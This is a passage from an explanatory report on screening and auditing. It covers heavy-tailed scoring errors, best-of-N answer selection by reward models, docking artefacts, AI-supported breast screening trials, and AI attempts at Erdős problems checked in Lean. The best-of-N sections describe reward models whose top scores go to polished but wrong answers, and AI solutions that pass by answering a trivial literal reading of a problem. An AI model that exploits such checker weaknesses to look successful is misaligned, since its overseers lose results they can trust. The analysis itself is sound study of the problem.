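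Errors can also be most variable for mediocre items. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The screen measures values outside the range from −1 to 1 perfectly, but adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 to values inside it. The average true value is 0.74 among the top 37% of items by score, but only 0.32 among the top 2%, where mediocre items with lucky errors have crowded out the excellent ones. Under ever stricter selection, the average then climbs slowly towards 1, rather than returning to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre items with higher true values are still more likely to get the highest scores. With independent normal errors, the average would rise without limit.

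The worst case on record is a theoretical example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which errors average zero and have the same variance for every item but have heavier tails for worse items. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected items falls without limit.

### Picking the best of many answers

Gui and colleagues study a common way to improve a language model's answers. The model generates N answers to a question, a second program called a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. In this report's terms, this is a pool of N items with a single audit.

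Their analysis rests on a curve, Q(u), which gives the average true value of answers at each percentile u of the scores. The expected value of the chosen answer is

∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

The weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the top percentiles as N grows. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Under this formula, a larger N can lower the expected value only if the curve falls somewhere. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the expected value also rises and then falls as N increases, so once an extra answer fails to help, no further answers will.

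When true values are bounded and errors are independent of them, the tail of the error distribution determines what the average true value of the selected items approaches as selection gets stricter. It approaches the best possible value with normal errors, a plateau between the overall average and the best with Laplace errors, and the overall average with Student-t errors. The same three outcomes occur for positives and negatives, for the same reason. Far into the tail, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a growing factor under a normal distribution, by a constant factor under a Laplace distribution, and hardly at all under a Student-t distribution.

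Gui and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. Their 54 main cases combined nine kinds of error with six levels of correlation between score and truth, from 0.5 to 0.95. The expected value peaked and then clearly fell in 24 cases, was still rising at 512 candidates in 20, and was flat or inconclusive in 10. The 24 cases with a fall were exactly those with Student-t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom. Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom must eventually cause a fall too, but only far beyond 512 candidates.

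A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the peak came at 12 candidates, and the loss from there to 512 candidates was 0.50 standard deviations of true value. When the correlation was 0.95, the peak came at 32 candidates and the loss was 0.30 standard deviations.

In a separate set of simulations, the errors were normally distributed but larger for bad items. Performance clearly fell in four of the six cases, and in the worst one selection ended up worse than random choice. One of those four screens had a rank accuracy (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.83, so ranking items fairly well on average did not prevent the fall.

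### How often real screens fail at the top

Gui and colleagues then looked for the same failure in real reward models and found it was uncommon. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, and to each of 1,319 simpler problems. Four reward models scored the answers, both with and without seeing the question. The share of correct choices fell clearly in one of these 16 combinations. When Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without seeing the questions, the share was highest with four candidates and 6 percentage points lower with 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct less often than the average answer.

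The unusual format may have disrupted the reward model's scoring more than the missing question did. In a further test, the researchers kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the clear fall disappeared.

They also analysed public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question from four language models released in 2024. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. All six involved one set of programming problems. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when choosing between two candidates and had fallen 6 points by 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was between 8 and 17 points worse than choosing at random.

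The wrong programs at the top of the list were polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code with a written description of what it did. The failures also depended on which model had written the programs. One reward model's top choices were better than average among programs by Llama 3 but worse than average among those by Claude 3 Haiku.

However, these failures were also visible in rank accuracy over the whole list. The six reward models had rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54 on the programming problems, which made them close to useless, or worse. Low rank accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from fewer candidates about as well as a direct check of the top did. The simulations show that a screen with a good average ranking can fail at the top, but the public data contain no clear example of one. With only 32 candidates per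 question, the data also can't reveal faults confined to the top 1% of scores, where an inspector with an oversampling ratio of 100 does all her audits. The docking programs used in virtual screening score much larger pools and are known to give some of their best scores in error.

The shape of the score distribution is a poor guide to the problem. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B gave to ordinary text from a language model and found them roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They took this as a sign that its errors were light-tailed too, but warned that the errors were probably not independent of quality. Yet Starling 7B is one of the three reward models that did harm from the start on the programming problems. Gui and colleagues tested a measure of the spread of the top scores as a predictor of failure, and it did worse than chance.

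### Calibrating the top scores

If the screen were calibrated, so that its scores were accurate probabilities, stricter selection could never lower the expected hit rate. A very high raw score that was weak evidence of a hit would become a modest probability and move down the list.

The objection is right but hard to act on. Many calibration methods fit a curve that always rises with the raw score. Such a curve changes the numbers but not the order, so the same negatives stay at the top. To move them down, the inspector must know that the hit rate falls at extreme scores, and she can learn this only from labelled items with extreme scores. A random sample of 1,000 labelled items contains, on average, only one from the top 0.1% of scores, so getting ten would take an average of 10,000 random audits.

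Auditing the top of the list directly takes far less work. At an oversampling ratio of 1,000, the hit rate was 36% with normal errors and 2.2% with Student-t errors. Ten audits at the top would find no hits about 1% of the time with normal errors and 80% of the time with Student-t errors, so even a handful of audits can expose a bad failure. Smaller differences take more audits to detect. Telling the Student-t screen from the Laplace screen, for example, means distinguishing about 2 hits per 100 audits from about 7.

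Once she knows that the top of the list is unreliable, she can recover much of the loss with a crude fix. In the Student-t example with 10,000 items and 100 audits, she finds about 6 positives by auditing the highest scores. If she instead picks 100 items at random from the roughly 410 that score above 1.1, she finds about 10. If she knows the likelihood ratios well enough to audit the items with scores closest to 1.37, she finds about 12.

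Gui and colleagues tested a repair of this kind on the public data. They used half of the questions to check whether the top eighth of answers was worse than average and, if so, to choose a smaller number of candidates. They then measured the result on the other half. The share of correct choices rose by 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by a little under 1 point across all 65. But they already knew which answers were correct, whereas an inspector has to do an audit to get each label.

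Gui and colleagues prove that good results up to one pool size never rule out worse results in a larger one, because a fault can be confined to scores so extreme that smaller pools almost never contain them. If a fault affects only the top one in 100,000 scores, the best-scored item has a 1% chance of being affected in a pool of 1,000 and is almost certain to be affected in a pool of a million. An inspector who enlarges her pool a thousandfold therefore needs to audit some of the new top-scored items before she relies on them.

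## Field tests in drug discovery, breast screening and mathematics

Chemists have already enlarged their pools more than a thousandfold. In 2016 they could choose among about 3.5 million molecules that suppliers kept in stock. Suppliers now also offer molecules they can make to order, and by 2023 there were over 29 billion to choose from. A laboratory can usually afford to test only dozens or hundreds of them. It often chooses these by *docking*, in which a program fits a model of each molecule into a cavity in the target protein and scores the fit. In one large screen this took about a second per molecule on a single processor core.

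### Three searches for molecules that block one enzyme

Chemists at the University of California, San Francisco, have docked ever larger libraries of molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. From a library of 99 million, they tested 44 molecules and found five that blocked the enzyme, a hit rate of 11%. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a search of 1.7 billion molecules that led to 1,521 tests and about twice the hit rate. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched 13.2 billion molecules and tested 241.

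| Library (K) | Molecules tested (B) | Oversampling ratio (K/B) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 2.3 million | 11% (5 hits) |
| 1.7 billion | 1,521 | 1.1 million | About twice the first |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 55 million | 44% (106 hits) |

Between the first two screens, the library grew 17-fold and the number of tests grew 35-fold, so the oversampling ratio fell by half. The hit rate doubled, although the lower ratio should have left it the same or reduced it if the chemists had tested the highest scorers with an unchanged program.

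Chance may explain part of this. Five hits in 44 tests are compatible with a true hit rate between about 4% and 25%. If the true rate in the first screen had been 22%, 44 tests would have produced five hits or fewer about 6% of the time. In the study of the 1.7-billion-molecule screen, smaller samples drawn from the 1,521 results gave a stable hit rate only once they contained several hundred molecules.

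The oversampling ratio is also a poor guide to how high the tested molecules ranked. In the first screen, the chemists took the million best-scoring molecules, grouped similar ones and removed any that resembled known inhibitors or molecules already in stock. They then picked 51, of which the supplier managed to make 44. These came from roughly the top 1% of the library but were not its 44 highest-scoring molecules.

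With so few tests, the measured improvement also depends on how a hit is defined. Mailhot and colleagues give hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the three screens. The 2% is one molecule out of 44, so they probably used a stricter cut-off than the one that gives 11% for the first screen. With their figures, the hit rate rises twelvefold between the first two screens instead of twofold.

The comparison between the two larger libraries is more informative because it uses equal numbers of tests. Mailhot and colleagues compared the 187 highest-scoring molecules tested from the 1.7-billion library with 187 tested molecules from the 13.2-billion library. The larger library, almost eight times the size, more than doubled the yield of fairly strong inhibitors, from 11 to 27. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons. The best inhibitor from the larger library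 was also nearly four times as potent as the best from the smaller one.

The two sets still differ in more than pool size. Chemists chose the molecules by hand in both cases, and by the third screen they had more experience with AmpC. The program docked molecules against four shapes of the enzyme in the second screen and one in the third. AmpC is also a familiar test case, so the gain may not carry over to less familiar proteins.

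To search 13.2 billion molecules, the researchers first applied a screen that takes even less computing than docking. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so they docked only the 360 million that carried such a charge. They used the results to test ChemSTEP, which starts with a random sample of the library, finds the best-scoring molecules in it and then picks similar ones to dock next. After the initial sample of 1% of the library, ChemSTEP found about 92% of the highest-scoring molecules by selecting another 0.5%. This saves computing time but cannot improve on docking everything, because ChemSTEP looks for the same high scores.

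### What random testing would have found

These screens compare docking with docking, and none of them provides a random baseline for calculating the lift.

Researchers have estimated the prevalence of binders for another protein, the D4 dopamine receptor. They docked 138 million molecules and tested 549 from high, middle and low positions in the ranking. Between 22% and 26% of the best scorers bound to the receptor. The hit rate fell steadily with the score, and none of the 106 worst-scoring molecules tested was a hit. The researchers multiplied the hit rate at each score by the number of molecules in the library with that score, and estimated that the library contained 453,000 binders. That is a prevalence of 0.33%, which gives a lift of about 70 at the top of the list.

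The estimate assumes that molecules with very bad scores never bind. But finding no hits in 106 tests doesn't rule out a hit rate of 2%, and most of the library scored even worse than the molecules in that group. If 2% of those molecules bind, the lift is only about 12. A few hundred tests of randomly chosen molecules would have narrowed this range considerably.

The flat stretch at the top of the D4 results resembles the plateau that Laplace errors produce. The researchers also added a human screen there. They chose 124 molecules from the best-scoring groups by looking at how each one fitted the receptor, and another 114 by score alone. About 24% of each set were hits, but those chosen by eye tended to bind more strongly.

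Adding made-to-order molecules to the library greatly reduced the share that resembled natural products, metabolites and drugs, but this doesn't seem to have made the library worse for docking. Chemists had reason to fear that it would, because proteins evolved to recognize natural molecules, and one explanation for the success of older collections was that they contained many similar molecules. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that 0.42% of in-stock molecules were virtually identical to a natural product, metabolite or drug, compared with 0.000022% of a library of 3 billion made-to-order molecules. However, the hits from five large docking screens resembled natural molecules and drugs hardly more than random molecules do.

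### When artefacts fill the top 100

Lyu and colleagues also examined how scores change as a library grows. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then compared the 5,000 best scores in random subsets of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in library size improved these scores by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off at a billion molecules.

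The very best scores improved faster than this, but many belonged to molecules that scored well because of a flaw in the scoring program. Some had an impossibly strained shape, and for others the program used the wrong electric charges or misplaced a hydrogen atom. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had a misplaced hydrogen. Such artefacts had almost disappeared below the top 100,000. They are so rare in the library as a whole that the small trials chemists run before a large screen usually miss them. The type of flaw also changes from one protein to the next.

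Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a library in which 0.001% of molecules are artefacts that outscore everything else. A library of a million contains ten of them, which take up 10% of the tests if a laboratory tests the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, and they take up every test. In general, if a share *a* of the library consists of such artefacts, their share of the tests is

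a × K/B,

until they fill the list at an oversampling ratio of 1/a. Here that ratio is 100,000, so a library of 10 million is already enough to waste all 100 tests. All three AmpC screens had oversampling ratios above a million. They could still find inhibitors because the chemists filtered and inspected the molecules rather than ordering the highest scorers automatically.

As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues propose spreading the tests over a wide range of ranks. A laboratory would pick 20 molecules from each of five ranges: 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on up to a million. The table shows the result if every artefact ranks above every other molecule.

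| Library size | Artefacts | Artefacts in the top 100 | Artefacts among 100 spread picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 million | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 60% |

In simulations where some artefacts had less extreme scores, spreading the picks from large libraries reduced the share that were artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

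Avoiding artefacts is useful only if the molecules tested instead are good candidates. In a library of a million, the lowest of the five ranges covers 90% of the molecules, so the 20 tested from it would be little better than random picks. In a library of a billion, the same range lies within the top 0.1%. Lyu and colleagues expected molecules across such a range to be about equally likely to bind, but later results suggest that it is still too wide. According to Mailhot and colleagues, hit rates in three large screens were highest at around the top 1 in 100,000, and artefacts began to appear within the top 1 in a million. For a library of a billion, this suggests picking molecules between about rank 1,000 and rank 10,000.

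Another remedy is a second screen with different flaws. If the first scoring program passes 10,000 artefacts and the second passes only 1% of those, 100 remain. Later programs for this purpose include *vScreenML v2.0*, a machine-learning classifier for reducing false positives in docking. A laboratory still has to test some of the molecules that pass both screens, because a classifier trained on known mistakes may not recognize a new kind.

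### A randomized trial in breast screening

The strongest comparison with standard practice comes from Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and if they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further examination, which may include a biopsy. The pool is the women who attend screening, and the audit is the recall examination. Reading is an intermediate screen, but it also uses the time of breast radiologists, who are in short supply.

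The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious spots on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the work involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years for women who had finished with screening.

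| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Hit rate among recalled women | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists working with the AI system found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, or 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings compared with 2.4 under standard reading. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer found at screening or during follow-up, so both groups had hit rates more than 30 times what random recalls would achieve.

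The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from allocating the readings better. The AI system also marked suspicious spots, which may have helped radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise have missed. A trial of the scores without the marks would separate the two effects.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the evidence on detection. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an announcement of the final results, reports 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but it did not establish a reduction.

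Known cancers, including those found at screening and interval cancers, totaled 420 with AI and 355 without. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. So most of the extra cancers found with AI probably had a match in the control group that was still undetected when follow-up ended. Earlier treatment may benefit some of the women whose extra cancers were found with AI, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

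Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

The same gap affects the reported sensitivity, because Gommers and colleagues could count only the known cancers in each group. The reported figures were 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If the control group also had 420 cancers, with 65 still undetected, its sensitivity was 62%. AI support would then have improved sensitivity by more than was published, but the benefit to the women would still be uncertain.

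### How cancers were distributed over the scores

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, breaks down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The system flagged about 1% of mammograms as "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

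| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Hit rate among recalled women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 | 36 | 1 | 8% |
| 10, not flagged | 2,385 | 227 | 72 | 30 | 32% |
| 10, extra high risk | 490 | 189 | 136 | 278 | 72% |

The flagged group contained 1.2% of the women and 56% of the cancers found. Its cancer detection rate was 278 per 1,000 women, about 45 times the average of 6.1. The 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 had six detected cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms that radiologists read.

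Human judgement still raised the hit rate a great deal. If the clinic had recalled all 490 flagged women, its hit rate would have been 28%, counting only known cancers. Radiologists dismissed 301 of the women, and the hit rate among the rest was 72%. Some of the dismissed women may have had cancer, so this comparison probably slightly overstates the radiologists' contribution.

The table also overstates how well the AI system ranks mammograms. Nobody examined a random sample of the women who were not recalled, and radiologists knew the scores when they decided whom to recall. They looked twice at mammograms with a score of 10 and once at the others, so they were more likely to find a cancer where the system had predicted one. The comparison between the randomized groups avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how cancers were distributed across the scores.

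All the reading took place at one Swedish centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. Swedish clinics also recall unusually few women by international standards. Where radiologists recall more women, the balance between extra cancers found and false alarms could differ.

### Choosing women for a scarce scan

MASAI used AI to decide how much attention each mammogram received. A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, is closer to the inspector's problem because it used AI to choose who should get magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), an expensive test. MRI finds many cancers that mammograms miss, but there are too few scanners and trained staff to offer it to everyone.

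In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used AI to score the mammograms of 59,354 women. They invited women who had a clear mammogram but a score in the top 6.9% to join a trial. About a third agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned half of these volunteers to MRI. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 (6.4%) had cancer.

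Salim and colleagues compare this with a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read. That trial found cancer in 1.65% of scans, so they describe their method as nearly four times as efficient. But they didn't randomly assign women to one method of selection or the other, and the trials took place in different countries, with women of different ages. In another study they cite, MRI found additional cancers in 2.3% of women at average risk, more than in the Dutch group, which was expected to have a higher yield. Baselines vary a lot between studies, and compared with the 2.3% rate, the new method is less than three times as efficient.

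Random assignment within ScreenTrustMRI tests whether women with high AI scores benefit from an MRI scan, but it doesn't measure the lift of the score. To measure that, the researchers would also have to scan some randomly chosen women with clear mammograms. At a hit rate of 2%, 559 such scans would find about 11 cancers, enough for a rough comparison.

### Sorting attempts at 700 open problems

In mathematics, a language model can write many proofs quickly, but an expert may need hours to check one. Thomas Bloom's website erdosproblems.com lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had an AI system built on Google's Gemini attempt the 700 problems then listed as open. The system also checked its own solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and human mathematicians examined those that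 passed.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the AI check | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

Along the way, the graders narrowed the 212 solutions to a shortlist of 27 for closer examination. The difference between 63 and 13 came from valid solutions that answered a literal or mistaken reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Human graders therefore had to work out what Erdős had meant as well as check whether each step followed.

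The AI system solved five of the 13 problems in ways that appeared to be new. The literature already contained solutions to the other eight. A revised version of the paper moved one problem out of the first group after its solution proved to be a rediscovery. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

The figure of 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, is misleading as a success rate. It combines new mathematics with corrections to a database, and the new solutions alone come to 0.7%. It leaves out any correct solutions among the 488 attempts that the AI check rejected. It also depends on how many of the 700 problems already had a forgotten solution, which reflects the choice of problems more than the system's ability.

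The hit rate among graded solutions was 6.5%, but without a random sample of the rejected attempts, nobody can tell how much of that was due to the AI check. The counting ceiling limits the check's lift to 700/212, or 3.3, which it reached only if it rejected no good solutions. If good solutions were as common among the rejected attempts as among the others, the lift was 1 and the check only reduced the number of solutions to read. Grading 50 rejected attempts at random would probably have exposed a check that bad, since at a rate of 6.5% about three of them would be good.

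### Audits by computer

Computer-checked proof has since made part of this auditing almost effortless. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in such detail that a small, trusted program can verify every step. The program either accepts or rejects the proof, so the audit budget can cover every attempt in the pool, with no need to screen them first.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test built on this principle. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems from the 652 still open in August 2026. Five AI models then had up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem, and a solution counted only if the checker accepted a proof or disproof of the exact statement. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. Unlike 13 out of 700, this is a success rate, because the researchers fixed the list in advance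 and every attempt went through the same reliable audit. But it describes performance on problems chosen to be hard, and AI systems had already solved several other famous Erdős problems by then, including the unit distance problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a different project, which ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean and resolved nine. They contrast this with First Proof, a competition in which people graded proofs written in ordinary language. Its second round needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees reading each one. The organizers would have to repeat that work for every new AI system they tested, whereas the Lean checker can audit another model's proofs with almost no extra work.

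Formal checking moves some of the human work to an earlier stage, because somebody must translate each problem into Lean and check that the translation is faithful. Seventeen of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős had no existing translation, so the researchers generated translations automatically and Bloom reviewed them. He had to review each problem once instead of reviewing every attempt, which saves a lot of work if many systems make many attempts. Requiring proofs in Lean also creates a new kind of miss, because a system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially when the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

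The checker can't make the judgements that reduced 63 correct solutions to 13. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *From Solvers to Research* that an accepted proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem or already be known. Both failures have happened with Erdős problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of them in January 2026, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean. Problem 397, then listed as open, turned out to have been a question in a Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2012. Two of the nine statements resolved in the larger Lean project concerned Problem 741, which depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The project's system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while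 a third version remained open.

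## Dividing a budget between screening and auditing

So far the inspector has had a fixed number of audits and has paid nothing for screening. If she pays for both from one budget, every item she screens leaves less money for audits. An audit with the Lean checker costs almost nothing, but a tax examination or a laboratory test can cost hundreds of times as much as screening an item.

### The break-even rule

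Let it cost c to screen an item and C to audit one. An inspector who screens K items and audits B of them spends Kc + BC. Dividing this by the number of hits, which is B times the hit rate, gives

cost per hit = (C + c × K/B) / hit rate.

Random auditing has a hit rate of p and no screening bill, so each hit costs C/p. Screening is cheaper when

lift > 1 + (c/C) × (K/B).

The last term is the total cost of screening divided by the total cost of auditing. If she screens 100 items per audit and an audit costs 100 times as much as a screening, the two totals are equal, so the screen must more than double the hit rate to be worthwhile. The normal-score screen multiplies it by 18. Rotterdam's welfare model, with a lift of about 1.5, could be worthwhile only if scoring everyone cost less than half as much as the investigations.

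A screen is never worth using if it costs at least as much as an audit (c ≥ C). In that case, the right-hand side of the rule is larger than K/B, the counting ceiling, which the lift can't exceed.

Multiplying both sides by B/K gives another form of the rule:

recall − B/K > c/C.

Screening is worth buying only if the share of positives she finds exceeds the share of the pool she audits by more than c/C, the cost of a screening divided by the cost of an audit. With the flag that has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, she can find 80% of the positives by auditing 5.75% of the pool. The difference is about 0.74, so the flag can be worth buying if an audit costs more than about 1.35 times as much as a screening. For the normal-score screen, the difference is largest when she audits the top 23% of the pool. It is then 0.54, so an audit must cost more than 1.85 times as much as a screening.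 For the very weak screen with a J of 0.0001 bits, the difference never exceeds 0.05, so that screen is worth buying only if an audit costs at least 21 times as much as a screening.

These figures leave out the cost of building a screen and checking that it works. An inspector has to spread that cost over all the hits she expects.

### The best oversampling ratio

Suppose an audit costs 100c, prevalence is 1%, and the inspector uses the normal-score screen. Random auditing costs 10,000c per hit. Screening 10 items per audit lowers this to about 1,910c, mostly spent on audits that find nothing, while screening 1,000 items per audit brings it to about 2,690c, mostly spent on screening. The cost per hit is lowest, at about 1,070c, when she screens about 80 items per audit, which gives a hit rate of 17%.

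With a budget of 20,000c, an auditor could do 200 random audits and expect two hits. At the best ratio of items screened to items audited, she screens about 8,800 items, audits 112 of them and expects between 18 and 19 hits. She doesn't need to find this ratio exactly, because any ratio between about 45 and 135 keeps the cost per hit within 5% of the minimum.

She can also find the best ratio without a formula for the scores. Auditing an item that has probability q of being a hit costs C/q per expected hit. If this cost for the last item she audits is below her average cost per hit, including screening, she can lower the average by auditing further down the list. If it is above the average, she should stop sooner and screen more items instead. At the best ratio the two costs are equal, so the last item she audits has a probability of C divided by the average cost per hit. Here that probability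 is 100/1,070, or about 9%.

The best ratio rises with the price of an audit:

| Cost of an audit | Best oversampling ratio | Hit rate | Cost per hit | Cost per hit, random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c | 4.5 | 3% | 189c | 200c |
| 10c | 13 | 7% | 342c | 1,000c |
| 100c | 80 | 17% | 1,070c | 10,000c |
| 1,000c | 470 | 33% | 4,500c | 100,000c |
| 10,000c | 2,700 | 52% | 24,400c | 1,000,000c |

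When audits become ten times as expensive, the best ratio rises only about sixfold. The share of the budget spent on screening therefore falls from 69% in the first row to 21% in the last.

The quality of the screen also matters. The next table keeps the price of an audit at 100c and varies how many standard deviations the average positive scores above the average negative.

| Boost to positives' scores | An audit must cost at least | Best oversampling ratio | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
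|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 21c | 6.5 | 1.2% | 8,920c |
| 0.5 | 5.1c | 24 | 2.6% | 4,800c |
| 1 | 2.6c | 50 | 7% | 2,140c |
| 1.5 | 1.85c | 80 | 17% | 1,070c |
| 2 | 1.5c | 100 | 32% | 620c |

With a weak screen, the inspector should screen fewer items per audit, since each screening tells her little. It might seem that a poor screen calls for more screening to make up for its errors, but that money does more good as audits. (A perfect screen would need exactly 100 items per audit, enough to supply one positive each time.)

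By the same calculation, raising the screen's boost from 1.5 to 2 would be worthwhile as long as the better screen cost no more than 2.7 times as much per item.

### When the number of audits is fixed

Many inspectors can't move money between screening and auditing. A hospital can't use its computing budget to hire radiologists at short notice, and a tax office may have a fixed staff of examiners. In these cases, how much to screen depends on whether the extra hits are worth the cost of screening, and the price of an audit is irrelevant.

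With 100 audits and the normal-score screen, enlarging the pool from 10,000 items to 100,000 costs about 4,000c in screening per extra hit, and enlarging it again to a million costs about 36,000c per extra hit. An inspector who could buy more audits at 100c each would do neither, because she can get hits for 1,070c each by buying screenings and audits together. If she can't buy more audits, the first enlargement makes sense whenever a hit is worth more than 4,000c. When screening costs almost nothing, she should keep enlarging the pool as long as the top of the list keeps improving, and how long it does depends on the screen's largest errors.

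*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests a screen that needs almost no extra computation. The screen scores segments of an AI video generator's output using numbers the generator has already computed, and the scores determine when a compute-intensive video model checks the output. With no checks, viewers of an unsafe stream saw 46.25 harmful frames on average. Checking the segments with suspicious scores cut this to 2.35, while using the same budget on random segments left 37.20. Checking every segment left 0.91, but took about 15 times as much checking on harmless streams.

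### Measuring only the doubtful items

Industrial statisticians studied how to divide work between cheap and expensive tests long before this, but their aim was to reduce the combined cost of measurements and wrong decisions for a manufacturer who has to accept or reject every item.

*A Bayes Decision Theoretic Approach to the Optimal Design of Screens* (Laws, 1997) gives the example of an electronic device whose internal voltage must lie within certain limits. Measuring that voltage means taking the device apart, so the manufacturer first measures a related voltage on the outside. In a two-stage design that Tang published in 1988, the manufacturer accepts items with clearly good readings, rejects those with clearly bad ones, and takes the costly measurement only for the rest.

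The limits of the doubtful range follow from comparing three costs. Suppose the first reading gives an item a probability q of being good. Let r be the loss from rejecting a good item and a the loss from accepting a bad one. Rejecting the item costs qr on average, accepting it costs (1 − q)a, and measuring it costs C but always leads to the right decision. Measuring is cheapest when

C/r < q < 1 − C/a.

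Such a range exists only if 1/r + 1/a is less than 1/C. For example, if both mistakes cost the same, a measurement must cost less than half as much as a mistake.

Laws applies the rule to Conn's syndrome, a rare form of high blood pressure. Some patients have a benign tumour and need surgery, while others have a more diffuse condition of the adrenal glands and need drugs. An exploratory operation reveals the cause, and a cheap blood test for potassium gives an indication of it. Laws set the loss from the operation at 7.5% of the loss from missing a tumour and 10% of the loss from treating a patient for a tumour that isn't there. Under the rule, doctors should operate to find the cause when the probability of a tumour is between 7.5% and 90%. Among 31 patients with a known diagnosis, the potassium level was enough to diagnose 14, all correctly, and left 17 for the operation. This is a generous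 test, because Laws had fitted the screen to the same 31 patients.

If there are too few surgeons for all the doubtful cases, Laws shows that the best response is to act as though the exploratory operation carried a greater loss. This narrows the range of tumour probabilities that warrant an operation from both ends, towards 43% with these losses. Laws sends the patients with the highest probabilities for treatment without an exploratory operation, whereas an inspector who wanted to find as many tumours as possible with a few operations would choose those patients.

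The cheap stage can itself have two steps. *A One-Sided Double Screening Procedure Using Individual Unit Misclassification Error* describes a method in which the manufacturer takes a second cheap measurement only if the first leaves an item undecided. This costs considerably less than taking both measurements on every item. It also rejects fewer good items, but slightly raises the risk of accepting bad ones.

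### Auditing before giving out a scarce benefit

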